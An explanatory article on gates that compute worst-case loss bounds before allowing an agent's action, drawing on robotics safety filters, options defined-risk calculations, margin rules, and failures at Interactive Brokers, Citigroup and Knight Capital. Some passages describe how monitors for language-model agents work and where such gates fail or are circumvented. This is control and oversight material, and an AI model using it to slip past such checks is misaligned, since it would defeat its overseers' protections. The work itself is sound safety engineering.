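# Computing the worst-case consequences of an autonomous agent's action before it is allowed

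## What a worst-case bound on an action is and what it requires

A worst-case bound on an action is a number that the loss from the action cannot exceed if a stated model of the world and its assumptions hold. Some automated systems compute this bound before allowing an action, and refuse the action if the bound is too large. Brokers do this for certain option trades, and F-16 fighters carry software that does something similar to avoid flying into the ground. Researchers have built versions for robots, cars and programs that learn by trial and error, and are now trying to extend the idea to language-model agents, which send emails, run code and operate websites on someone's behalf.

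The arrangement is much the same across fields. An agent (a pilot, a trading program, a learned controller) proposes an action, and a separate component, the gate, examines the proposal before it takes effect and then allows, blocks or replaces it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) defines a gate for tool-using software agents by exactly these three decisions, and requires the decision to come before the action commits because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. In aerospace, the gate sits between the controller and the machine. It receives the current state and the controller's desired command, and passes on the closest safe command, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) explains. The safety guarantee holds for any controller, which is mainly useful because engineers can verify a small gate and leave a large neural network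 unverified.

### The bound

The calculation starts from a world model, a description of how the state changes after each action. Write s for the present state and a for the proposed action. Let w stand for one complete course of behaviour by the environment: the gust at second three, the price that falls overnight, the pedestrian who steps out. The disturbance set W contains every w that the designer assumes possible. The horizon T marks how far into the future the calculation counts losses. Last comes the fallback, an action or manoeuvre that the designer has chosen in advance and that takes over from the agent once a is done. Then

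B(s, a) = the maximum, over every w in W, of L(s, a, w, T)

where L is the total loss up to time T if the system starts in s, takes action a and then follows the fallback, while the environment behaves as w. The gate allows a if B(s, a) is no more than a limit c, which somebody has to set.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) takes a maximum of the same kind and then searches for the action that makes it smallest. A gate does less, since it only compares the maximum for the agent's proposed action with c. In the paper's toy example, a car drives at 1 metre per second near a round obstacle, and a hidden fault may flip its steering at any moment, so that a right turn becomes a left turn. W contains every pattern of flips. A right turn that clears the obstacle with working steering hits it under one of those patterns, so the worst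 case is a crash. Driving straight involves no steering command to flip, and it stays safe under every pattern.

The bound assumes that the fallback takes over after a, although the agent will in fact carry on, because this avoids having to predict the agent, which nobody can do. If the fallback would still keep losses within the limit after a, the gate can allow a, wait for the next proposal and refuse that one if necessary. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) prove in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that, in systems without random disturbances, one step of the fallback from any state in which it succeeds leads to another such state. The gate can therefore always refuse a proposal and still keep losses within the limit.

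The limit applies to each action separately, so a hundred payments with a bound of $500 each can lose $50,000. A daily limit holds only if the state includes the running total. In Ray's main example, an assistant for email and payments, one rule uses a counter to add up the day's transfers to each recipient, and the gate blocks any transfer that would push that total over a cap.

### Worst case, average and quantile

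A worst case is one way to turn an uncertain loss into a number. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, imagine an agency that demands a deposit from a robot's owner to cover any costs the robot may incur. A risk-neutral agency would ask for the expected cost, and a very cautious one would ask for the cost of the worst outcome. Value at risk, a quantile of the loss, lies between them. At the 5% level, it is the smallest sum that the loss has at most a 5% chance of exceeding.

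Suppose an agent runs an online shop and has to move the customer database. If the agent keeps the shop open during the move (action A), the move costs nothing in 98 cases out of 100, but in the other two it garbles orders and costs $2,000. If it closes the shop first (action B), the shop loses $60 in sales on nine days in ten and $300 on one day in ten.

| Measure | A: shop open | B: shop closed |
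|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $40 | $84 |
| Value at risk, 5% level | $0 | $300 |
| Worst case | $2,000 | $300 |

A has the lower loss by the average and the quantile, but B has the lower loss in the worst case. If the garbled orders cost $10,000 instead, A's expected loss rises to $200, and B then has the lower average too. A's value at risk stays at $0, because the two bad cases in a hundred lie beyond the 5% cut-off, where the size of a loss makes no difference. Conditional value at risk does take size into account. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) explains the 5% version as the mean result over the worst 5% of scenarios, which for A is $800 with the original figures and $4,000 with the larger loss. Majumdar and Pavone note that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced value at risk with this measure in its 2014 guidelines on market risk.

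A worst-case bound doesn't use probabilities, so the designer has to say what can happen but not how often. This helps when nobody knows the odds, but it causes a problem when W includes something extremely unlikely. If W includes a fire that destroys the shop's only server, A and B get the same enormous bound. Such a bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but too large to separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. Majumdar and Pavone give the example of an autonomous car that "would never leave the garage" because its goal is never to crash.

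A gate can use much less computation by checking only the form of an action instead of calculating its consequences, for example by forbidding deletions and payments to strangers. By itself, such a rule does not limit the harm an action can cause. A ban on deletions blocks the harmless removal of a scratch file but allows an agent to overwrite the customer table with blanks. The form of an action bounds its harm only when something outside the agent links that form to the outcome, as when a contract caps the loss on an options position.

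### Acceptable now, and doomed

The loss L presupposes a specification, a precise statement of which outcomes are unacceptable. For a vehicle it may be as simple as "no contact with the wall". Checking that the present state meets the specification is easy, but it is not enough. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but it cannot stop in time. A vehicle at speed v that brakes at rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, a formula used in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007). With hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs about 125 metres. It will reach the wall in 14 thousandths of a second. To stop within two feet, it would have to be going 7 miles an hour or less.

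Control theorists therefore distinguish two sets of states. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines the constraint set as all the states in which the system must stay, and a safe set as a part of it that the system can stay in forever under some choice of controls. For the car and the wall, the largest safe set consists of the states in which v² is at most 2a times the remaining distance. From any other state short of the wall, a crash is inevitable. If the environment can interfere, the requirement is stricter, because each state in the safe set must have some course of action that avoids every unacceptable outcome, whatever the environment does within W. Shields for learning agents compute such sets in advance. The bound B gives the same test if a crash counts as a loss of 1, everything else counts as 0, and c is 0. The gate then allows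 an action only if the fallback avoids a crash afterward under every w.

The worst case also depends on how other things in the scene move. If the obstacle approaches at speed u, the car has to stop and then back away, and Fraichard's distance grows to (v + u)²/2a, which is four times the distance for a stationary obstacle when the two speeds are equal. The horizon can't be short either, because a gate that checks only one second ahead may allow a manoeuvre that is free of collisions for only that second. Fraichard concludes that in general the horizon ought to be infinite, but a simulation can't run forever. Hobbs and colleagues describe the usual solution, in which the gate simulates the fallback up to T and checks both that the path stays acceptable and that it ends somewhere the system can remain indefinitely, such as at rest in a safe place.

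### Six conditions

B(s, a) is easy to write down. The number limits real losses only if all of the following hold.

1. The designer can list the outcomes that matter, or at least enclose them. Nobody lists every path a car might take in the next two seconds, but a large enough circle contains them all. It is much harder to draw a circle around what follows from an email, because that depends on what its readers decide to do. Effects that no one can list or cap in advance are open-ended consequences.

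2. The disturbance set is bounded and true, meaning that whatever actually happens lies inside it. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, call the dependence on a valid model the fundamental limitation of all such analysis. Wide bounds shrink the safe set and leave the agent little room; with narrow ones the guarantee may not apply to the real machine. They had a small quadrotor learn to fly up and down near the ground behind a gate, and then switched on a fan. The vehicle had never met that disturbance, which could drive it into the ground even under the gate's own safe policy. A further check, which compared the observed disturbance with the assumed one, made the vehicle retreat in time. A false W can also go unnoticed for years. Fraichard found that several museum tour-guide robots treated walking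 visitors as stationary objects, yet had worked in crowds without noticeable collisions. His conjecture was that the visitors had been doing the avoiding.

3. Someone can measure the loss. Majumdar and Pavone simply require costs in money. In Ray's assistant, a counter can check a cap on transfers, but a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients depends on a fallible judge of what counts as personal information.

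4. A fallback exists. A car can stop. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot, and needs a safe circle to fly instead. For software, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes substitutes such as saving a draft in place of sending an email, or logging a database change without making it. Doing nothing is often the fallback, and Ray's basic theory assumes that a block has no outside effect. That seems fair for a newsletter and doubtful for a payment due at noon.

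5. The computation finishes before the answer is due. The standard exact method for safe sets requires effort that grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) points out. A grid with 100 values per variable has ten billion points for five variables, and ten billion times as many for ten. Wang and colleagues recommend classical methods for systems with few variables and known equations, and learned approximations for larger ones.

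6. The agent cannot act except through the gate. The classic statement comes from computer security. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, demanded that a mechanism which checks every access to programs and data be tamper-proof, always in use, and small enough for complete analysis and testing. GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, suspended its memory checks during most of its own work on behalf of users, and with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. *Kairos* (2026), a monitor for language-model agents, follows the same principle and intercepts everything that passes in or out of the host machine.

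### Two ways for a gate to be wrong

A gate can err by allowing a harmful action or by blocking a harmless one. If all six conditions hold, a worst-case gate never allows a loss above its limit, but it also blocks some actions that would have turned out fine. Engineers call such a gate conservative. Unnecessary interventions can defeat the gate's purpose if they lead people to switch it off. During the development of the F-16's ground-collision system, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off, which would leave them without its protection. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with a lift door, where reopening unnecessarily is better than closing on a passenger.

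A gate that blocks every action lets no harm through, and Ray observes that it can earn a valid statistical certificate that way. So a low rate of missed harm means little unless one also knows how much harmless work the gate refuses. Mootz and colleagues prove a minimum for how much it must refuse. They sort recorded actions into cells of cases that the gate treats alike. If a cell contains even one harmful action, a gate that must let no recorded harm through has to refuse the whole cell, including its harmless actions. The same count works for rules about an action's form. Suppose a log holds 1,000 harmless actions, 200 of them deletions, and one deletion that did damage. To block that one, a rule that treats all deletions alike must refuse the other 200, a fifth of the harmless actions.

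Ray shows that, as long as blocking does not change what the agent proposes next, there is a minimum rate of false blocks for each rate of missed harm. No rule or combination of rules using the same information can get below that minimum. Moving the threshold only trades one error for the other. To reduce both, the gate needs better information about the state or about what the action will do.

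## Trades whose largest loss is fixed by contract

Options trading easily meets most of these six conditions. An option is a contract that gives its buyer the right to buy a share (a call) or sell one (a put) at a set price, the strike, until an expiry date. The buyer pays a premium, which the seller keeps whatever happens. One contract usually covers 100 shares, so a premium of $2 per share costs the buyer $200.

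Someone who owns a call with a strike of $105 will use it at expiry only if the share trades above $105. If the share trades at $112, the owner can buy at $105 and sell at $112, so the call is worth $7. If it trades at $100, the call is worthless. In general, at a share price of S, a call with strike K is worth the larger of S − K and zero, and a put is worth the larger of K − S and zero. Traders call this amount the intrinsic value, and the seller owes it at expiry. A buyer therefore can't lose more than the premium. The seller of a put can lose at most the strike less the premium, because a share can't fall below zero, but there is no limit on what the seller of a call can lose.

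By combining options, a trader can build a defined-risk position, a set of trades whose largest possible loss the contracts themselves fix.

### Finding the largest loss

Take any set of options on one share with one expiry date. The profit at expiry, per share, is

P(S) = N + q₁v₁(S) + q₂v₂(S) + …

where N is the net premium received (negative if the trader paid more than they received), v₁ is the intrinsic value of the first option, and q₁ is the number of those options bought, counted as negative if the trader sold them. A graph of each intrinsic value consists of two straight lines that meet at the strike. The graph of P therefore consists of straight pieces too, and its slope changes only at strikes.

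P follows a straight line between neighbouring strikes, and between zero and the lowest strike, so its lowest value in each of these ranges is at one end. Above the highest strike, all the puts are worthless, and each further dollar on the share price changes P by the number of calls bought minus the number sold. If that difference is negative, the loss grows without limit. Otherwise, no price above the highest strike is worse than the highest strike itself.

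A gate can run this as a short procedure:

1. Check that all the options are on the same share and expire on the same date.
2. Subtract the calls sold from the calls bought. If the result is negative, refuse the trade, because it has no largest loss.
3. Compute P at a share price of zero and at every strike.
4. Take the lowest result and multiply it by 100. If that is a loss above the limit, refuse the trade.

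The same procedure covers shares, because a share is always worth S, like a call with a strike of zero. A trader who owns 100 shares can therefore sell one call and still pass the second step.

A trade's worst case can be an ordinary closing price rather than a crash or a boom. *Advanced options strategies (Level 3)*, a guide from the US retail broker Robinhood, gives the example of a trader who buys a put for $5.85 per share and a call for $7.70 per share, each covering 100 shares at a strike of $100. The trader profits from a large move in either direction. The largest loss, the whole $1,355 paid, occurs if the share closes at exactly $100, so a gate that tested only extreme prices would miss it.

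The disturbance set here is every price from zero upward, so unlike the quadrotor's, it can't turn out to be too small.

Regulators use the same calculation to set margin, the deposit that a broker demands from a customer, much like the deposit that Majumdar and Pavone imagine for robots. In a notice in the Federal Register (2012), FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, proposed that the margin on the options sold in a spread (a combination of bought and sold options) should be the smaller of the standard margin and the "maximum potential loss". To find that loss, the broker adds up the options' intrinsic values at each strike in the spread and takes the worst total. The proposal leaves out a price of zero, which is safe because it requires equal amounts of bought and sold puts, and of bought and sold calls. Matching the puts makes P flat below the lowest strike, so zero is no worse than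 that strike, and matching the calls makes P flat above the highest strike.

The gate has to run the procedure on the whole position an order would leave behind. Selling a call that the trader owns looks harmless, but that call may be the only cover for another call the trader has sold. The timing of trades within an order matters for the same reason. If a trader sells a call first and the order to buy the covering call then fails, the trader is left with a position the gate would have refused. Robinhood warns that opening the options one at a time carries risks, and describes multi-leg orders, in which all the options must trade at the same moment on one exchange.

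### An iron condor

An iron condor is a bet that a share will stay within a range. Suppose a share trades at $100. The trader sells a put at $95 and a call at $105, and buys a put at $90 and a call at $110 as protection. The premiums received exceed those paid by $1.50 per share. The procedure needs only five prices:

| Share price at expiry | Puts | Calls | Net premium | Profit per share | Profit on 100 shares |
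|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$5 | $0 | +$1.50 | −$3.50 | −$350 |
| $90 | −$5 | $0 | +$1.50 | −$3.50 | −$350 |
| $95 | $0 | $0 | +$1.50 | +$1.50 | +$150 |
| $105 | $0 | $0 | +$1.50 | +$1.50 | +$150 |
| $110 | $0 | −$5 | +$1.50 | −$3.50 | −$350 |

The trader can lose at most $350. The loss stays at $350 when the share price is above $110, because the trader has bought one call and sold another. If the company goes bankrupt, the sold put costs $95 per share and the bought put brings in $90. If a takeover bid doubles the share price, the two calls offset each other in the same way.

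A simpler gate might treat the condor as two separate trades, a pair of puts and a pair of calls, each with a premium of $0.75. Each pair can lose at most $5 less $0.75 per share, or $425 on 100 shares, so the two largest losses add up to $850. This bound is valid, because the total loss can't exceed the sum of the largest losses on its parts, but it's loose, because the share can't finish both below $90 and above $110. With a limit of $500, this gate would refuse a trade that can't lose more than $350. The Federal Register notice gives the same reason for treating such combinations as one position.

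For condors on two different companies, adding the largest losses no longer overstates the worst case. Both shares can leave their ranges in the same week, so two such condors can lose a total of $700. The sum holds however closely the two share prices move together, so the gate doesn't need to estimate a correlation.

### Uncovered calls and stop orders

Without the protective call at $110, the call sold at $105 is uncovered, and the second step of the procedure rejects it. Brokers allow some customers to sell such calls, but they can't set the deposit at the largest loss, because the loss has no limit. Interactive Brokers' *US Options Margin* sets the deposit at the price of the call plus the larger of two amounts, which are 10% of the share price and 20% of the share price less the gap between the share price and the higher strike. With the share at $100 and the call at $2, the deposit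 is $17 per share, or $1,700 per contract. If the share is at $150 at expiry, the seller loses $4,300.

Traders often try to limit such a loss with a stop order, an instruction to close the position once the price reaches a set level. This caps the loss only if the trade goes through near that level. Suppose the seller sets a stop to buy the call back when the share reaches $108. The share closes at $104, a company announces a takeover bid overnight, and the first trade the next morning is at $140. The seller buys back a call worth at least $35 per share, for a loss of $3,300 or more. A trader who also owned the $110 call could lose no more than $5 per share, less the net premium, at any opening price.

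A stop order is a fallback that someone still has to carry out, in a market that may have moved, whereas the bought call is in place when the trade begins.

### A trading agent behind a gate

*mandate*, a GitHub project that one person built for a hackathon in 2026, is a language-model agent that traded options in a simulated account with no human approving its orders. The agent had no access key for the broker and could trade only through a gate. The gate refused any position whose largest loss it could not compute, any position above a dollar cap, and any order that would push the total open risk (the amount at stake in all current positions) above a second cap. Changing a cap without a deliberate signing procedure blocked further trading. A separate program with no language model closed positions when their value reached levels recorded at the start.

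The account ran from 28 August to 4 September. According to the project's own record, every position had a defined risk within its cap and every order went through the gate. In a planned test, the gate refused a stock order that was too large. The account still fell from $100,000 to $85,529, a loss of 14.5%.

The caps limited how much the agent could have at risk at one time, and once a losing position closes, its risk no longer counts towards the total. Suppose the cap on open risk is $5,000 and the agent loses $2,400 on each of six trading days. It never has more than $5,000 at risk, but it ends the period $14,400 down. With a running total like the one in Ray's assistant, the gate could limit the loss over a week by requiring that

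losses already taken + largest losses on open positions + largest loss on the proposed position ≤ the weekly limit

With a weekly limit of $5,000, an account of $100,000 could not end the week below $95,000, as long as the contracts settle as expected. Orders to close positions need a check too. In a thin market, an agent might pay $5.50 per share to close the iron condor above, although the contracts could never cost it more than $5. It would lose $400 on a position with a bound of $350.

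Without a running limit, a trader can respond to losses by making the next trade larger. In December 2025, members of InsideOptions, an online trading group, lost about $50 million on iron condors tied to the S&P 500 index. They had kept increasing their positions as the index moved outside their target range, a version of the gambling strategy of doubling the stake after each loss. The contracts capped the loss on each condor. But a trader who starts with one condor that can lose up to $350 and doubles the number after every loss is down $10,850 after five maximum losses in a row.

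The mandate project ran for only one week and with simulated money, so it can't show how well its gate would work in a real market. However, on 31 August its connection to the broker failed for 90 minutes while the market was open, and neither the agent nor the program that closed positions could act. If a position had reached its stop level in that time, the program could not have closed it. The contracts still limited the loss on each position to the same amount, because the protective options required no message to the broker. In the previous section's terms, the fallback for a defined-risk position is to hold it until expiry, which works even if the program has crashed.

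### Early exercise

Holding a position until expiry is a safe fallback only if the options settle together, as the formula for P assumes. The owner of a European-style option can exercise (use) it only at expiry, while the owner of an American-style option can also exercise it on any earlier day. When an owner exercises early, the clearing house picks someone who has sold the same option to take the other side of the trade, which is called assignment.

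Suppose the share in the iron condor falls to $92 and the clearing house assigns the $95 put to the trader a week early. The trader must now buy 100 shares for $9,500. They still own the $90 put, which lets them sell the shares for at least $9,000, so their loss is still limited to $350 for now. But a trader who set aside only $350 may not have $9,500. Robinhood's *Expiration, exercise, and assignment* explains that the broker learns of an assignment only after the market closes, so the customer cannot exercise the protective option until the next trading day. In the meantime, the account may be in deficit or face a margin call, a demand for more money. If the trader or the broker sells the protective put to raise cash and keeps the shares, the loss is no longer limited to $350.

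Dividends can push the loss above the bound even if the trader makes no mistakes. Owners of calls receive no dividends, so when a share is about to pay one, some of them exercise early to get it. The seller then has to deliver shares, and a seller who has none owes the dividend. In Robinhood's example, the dividend is $1 per share, or $100 per contract. For the iron condor, that raises the largest loss from $350 to $450 if the share stays above $110.

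The best-known failure of this kind came from the early exercise of an option in a box spread. To build such a spread, a trader might buy a $50 call and a $60 put, and sell a $60 call and a $50 put. At expiry the four options together are worth exactly $10 at every share price, so the procedure finds the same profit at zero and at both strikes. In January 2019 a member of the Reddit forum WallStreetBets tried a box spread through Robinhood with $5,000 and told other members that it could not lose. The options were American-style, so their holders could exercise them before expiry. After someone exercised one that the trader had sold, the remaining options no longer cancelled out, and liquidating the position left a loss of more than $57,000. While open, the spread had exposed the trader to as much as $212,500 in risk.

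Robinhood then stopped its customers from opening box spreads. FINRA later gave the company the largest fine it had ever levied, partly because Robinhood had given customers false or misleading information about several matters, including the risk of loss in certain option trades.

A gate can avoid early exercise by accepting only European-style options. Index options at Robinhood, for example, can't be exercised early and settle in cash. FINRA's 2012 proposal required the options in a spread to be all American-style or all European-style. In a mixed spread, a trader could be assigned early on an American-style option before being able to exercise the European-style option meant to cover it. The proposal also kept a special rule that let customers borrow against a bought box spread made of European-style options.

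### Assignment around expiry

The formula for P covers price changes only up to expiry, but options on individual shares settle in shares, whose price keeps moving afterwards. Suppose the share in the iron condor closes at $107 on a Friday. The $110 call expires worthless, and the owner of the $105 call exercises it. By the formula, the trader has lost $50. But if they own no shares, they must buy 100 on Monday to cover the sale, without the $110 call to cap the price. If the share opens at $130, the loss is $2,350.

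The trader can also end up with shares if an expected assignment doesn't happen. If the share closes at $111, both calls have value, and the broker automatically exercises the trader's $110 call. Just after the close, bad news comes out and the share drops to $90. The owner of the $105 call has until the evening to tell their broker not to exercise it, and does so. Unless the trader has also cancelled in time, they own 100 shares bought at $110 and are down $1,850. Robinhood calls such cases rare, but confirms that the loss can exceed its "theoretical max".

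The usual remedy is to close the position before expiry. Robinhood may do this for customers whose accounts are at risk, but it promises only its best effort. Closing also requires someone to act at the right time, so it has the same weakness as a stop order. A 90-minute outage on the last afternoon before expiry could let the loss exceed the contractual cap, even if the same outage on a Monday would not.

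All of these figures hold only if the seller of the protective option pays. A clearing house guarantees options that trade on an exchange. For privately arranged options, FINRA's proposal recognised a spread only if the same broker issued and guaranteed every option in it. Otherwise the customer had to post margin on the sold options as if the bought ones did not exist.

### Several expiry dates

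The procedure first rejects positions with more than one expiry date, because ignoring the dates could lead to a serious error. Suppose a trader sells a call that expires in March and buys one with the same strike that expires in January. The March call costs more because it lasts longer, so the trader receives money overall. A gate that ignored the dates would calculate that the two calls cancel out at every price, leaving a certain profit. But after the January call expires, the March call is uncovered and the possible loss is unlimited. FINRA's definition of a spread excludes this case by requiring that the sold options expire no later than the bought ones.

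If the dates are reversed, the trader sells the January call, buys the March call and pays, say, $2 per share overall. If the January call's owner exercises it, the trader can exercise the March call to get the shares. Apart from dividends and fees, the loss can't exceed $200 while the trader keeps the March call. The exact profit in January is harder to compute because the March call will still have two months left, and its price will depend on what other traders expect. A gate can avoid predicting that price by counting the March call at its intrinsic value. An American-style option is always worth at least that much, since its owner can exercise it immediately. The graph of P then consists of straight pieces again, and the procedure gives a valid but often loose bound. A tighter bound requires a model of option prices, which brokers use when they compute margin from a set of price scenarios.

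## Stress scenarios and order limits in trading

Many positions have no contract that caps their loss. If a gate's calculation includes every possible price, the worst-case loss on an uncovered call is infinite, so the bound is useless. Brokers get a usable number by limiting the disturbance set to a short list of price moves.

Portfolio margin, a scheme for larger customers of US brokers, sets the deposit at the largest loss a customer's whole position would suffer across a range of supposed jumps in the price of a share or index. The Options Clearing Corporation, the clearing house for US exchange-traded options, runs the calculation, revaluing the position after each jump. The jumps run from −8% to +6% for large broad indexes, 10% either way for other broad indexes, and 15% either way for single shares.

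Take the uncovered call from the previous section. The share trades at $100, and the trader sells a call with a strike of $105 for $2 per share. With a month left until expiry, a standard pricing formula gives roughly these results immediately after each jump:

| Move | Share price | Value of the call | Seller's result on 100 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15% | $85 | $0.05 | +$195 |
| −5% | $95 | $0.80 | +$120 |
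| None | $100 | $2 | $0 |
| +5% | $105 | $4.10 | −$210 |
| +15% | $115 | $11 | −$900 |
| +40% (not on the list) | $140 | $35 | −$3,300 |

The largest loss on the list is $900. If the share opens at $140, as in the earlier takeover example, the seller loses more than three times that. The calculation was correct, but it covered only moves of up to 15%. Brokers also demand more money or close the position as losses grow, but this fallback has the same weakness as a stop order.

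The same list determines how much a customer can borrow. A customer must put up $15 for every $100 of shares they buy, so they can hold shares worth about 6.67 times their own money, compared with twice under the ordinary rules, generally. If the shares fall by 25% overnight, the customer loses the $15 and the broker has to recover another $10 from them for each $100 of shares.

The calculation also assumes that some prices move together. The clearing house lets 90% of the profit on a fund that tracks one broad US index offset the loss on a fund that tracks another. If the two indexes diverge unexpectedly, the true loss can exceed the calculated one. Adding up the largest losses on two iron condors needed no such assumption. Portfolio margin also avoids it for single shares, because it allows no offset between different companies.

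Longer lists would miss fewer disasters but make trading more expensive. If the list for single shares went up to +40%, the seller of this call would need a deposit of $3,300 to earn $200.

### Oil below zero

A futures contract fixes a price now for a purchase at a later date, and a cash-settled one pays only the difference between that price and the final one. On 20 April 2020 the price of the US oil future for May delivery fell below the range that some brokers' software treated as possible, settling at −$37.63 a barrel. Bloomberg (2021) reported that traders blamed the fall on storage problems and the pandemic slowdown.

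Interactive Brokers' customers held cash-settled contracts tied to that price. According to the CFTC's *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021), an order by the US futures regulator, the broker's price feed rejected negative prices as errors. Customers could not see them or enter sell orders once the price fell below zero. The fallback, a system that normally closed positions when a customer's deposit ran short, failed for the same reason as the bound. It received no negative prices, so it overvalued the accounts and left the positions open.

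The deposit calculation also assumed that prices could not go below zero. To buy one of these contracts, a customer had to deposit the smaller of $8,462.50 and the contract's full value, which is the most a buyer could lose if the price fell to zero. A customer who bought a contract for 1,000 barrels at $2.50 a barrel that afternoon would have deposited $2,500 and lost $40,130 at settlement. Even the usual deposit of $8,462.50 would have covered only about a fifth of that loss. The CFTC found that the smaller deposit let customers open more than three times as many contracts as the usual one.

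Zero is a safe lower limit for a share price, because a shareholder owes nothing more if the company fails. Oil prices can fall below zero, because a buyer of physical oil has to store it and may pay to avoid taking delivery.

Interactive Brokers paid 272 customers more than $82.57 million. It based each payment on the difference between zero and the actual final price of −$37.63, the part of the loss its software had treated as impossible. The CFTC also imposed a $1.75 million penalty. The firm told Bloomberg that it had paid $102 million in restitution, more than the order required.

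CME Group, which owns the exchange, had also been publishing notices since 3 April warning that prices could go negative, and Interactive Brokers was already testing changes to its software. Afterwards, the firm stopped customers from opening new positions in cash-settled futures within five trading days of a contract's last trading day.

### Checks before an order reaches the exchange

Margin limits the risk of a position, but a faulty program can build an enormous position before anyone recalculates the margin. When the SEC (2010), the US securities regulator, adopted Rule 15c3-5, it gave the example of an algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second. If each order is for 300 shares at $20, two minutes of malfunction produce 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The rule ended "naked" access, in which some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name with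 no prior checks.

A broker with direct access to an exchange must now have controls that check orders before they enter the market. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) describes the main ones:

- The gate must reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a total credit or capital limit set in advance.
- It must reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier orders.
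- It must reject orders in securities that the customer or broker may not trade, and orders that break other rules that apply before entry.

The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the financial checks. It can use software from an exchange or another outside firm, but not from the customer or a business tied to the customer. Only the broker can adjust the limits during the day. These rules are a version of Anderson's requirement that a checking mechanism be tamper-proof. A broker may delegate some regulatory checks to another broker that knows the end customer better, but remains responsible for them.

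These checks limit the size of orders and don't calculate losses. When a customer buys shares outright, limiting the order's size also limits the loss, because a $10,000 purchase can't lose more than $10,000. But there is no limit on what a customer can lose by selling borrowed shares, because the price they must later pay to buy the shares back has no ceiling. According to the SEC staff, the dollar limits are matters of business judgement. The rule doesn't apply to futures, so it didn't cover the oil trades.

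### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

A gate of this kind failed in London on 2 May 2022, a public holiday. A trader at Citigroup wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. One tool for working out the list of shares was unavailable, so the trader used the order system directly. It had one field for the value of the sale and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the second. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the trader created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two regulators that fined the firm.

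The trader then checked one figure, which should have shown the basket's value. The price feed behind it was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields displayed the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them.

At 8:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that 65 came from hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest came from soft blocks. One soft block applied to any basket worth more than $100 million, but because there was no price feed, its warning, at the bottom of the list, read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and chose to override. A last window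 showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

The FCA's press release puts the amount that went to the trading algorithm at $189 billion, while its notice also gives the figure of $196 billion. Both are right, because they refer to different stages:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
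| Sent on to the electronic trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Not accepted there | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended while trading | 242 | $163 billion |

The trading system rejected seven orders because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday. Adding their $7 billion to the $248 billion gives the $255 billion that the press release describes as blocked.

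The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the day, which limited the damage. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes. At 9:07 the trader opened a risk report, saw a large and growing bet against European shares, and went back to find the error. After several attempts, he or she cancelled the orders at 9:10. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and the firm lost $48 million.

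The team that was supposed to watch such orders was on leave. Its replacements received 284 alerts about large orders and passed none of them on. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the cancellation. The two regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in total.

The regulators put most weight on the lack of a hard block on a basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The London system had a hard limit of $2 billion on each order, but 349 orders just below that limit could total almost $700 billion. Citigroup also had a hard block on orders above 95% of a share's average daily trading volume, but it applied only to orders that went straight to exchanges, and the orders in this basket went to an algorithm first. The FCA concluded that either block,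 had it applied, would have stopped every order in the basket.

Citigroup added both within two weeks. The basket limit in London is also $4 billion, which is still 69 times what the trader meant to sell. A $3 billion mistake would pass that limit and would be stopped only if it exceeded another hard limit or someone read a warning. The $100 million soft block was much closer to the right size, but it depended on a price feed and on the trader's attention, and both failed that morning.

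### What a limit must add up

The loss at Knight Capital, a US broker, shows why limiting the size of each order isn't enough. On 1 August 2012, its software malfunctioned while handling 212 small customer orders and sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* reports more than 4 million trades in 397 million shares. The average trade was about 100 shares, too small for any sensible limit on trade size to catch.

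A limit must also add purchases and sales together instead of offsetting them. According to the SEC, Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of some shares and owing $3.15 billion of others. The difference was only $350 million, but the shares were in different companies whose prices could move separately, and Knight lost over $460 million. A limit on the sum would have applied to the full $6.65 billion.

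Knight had firm-wide capital limits. But the tool that monitored them wasn't connected to order entry, so exceeding a limit did not stop the orders, as Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under Rule 15c3-5.

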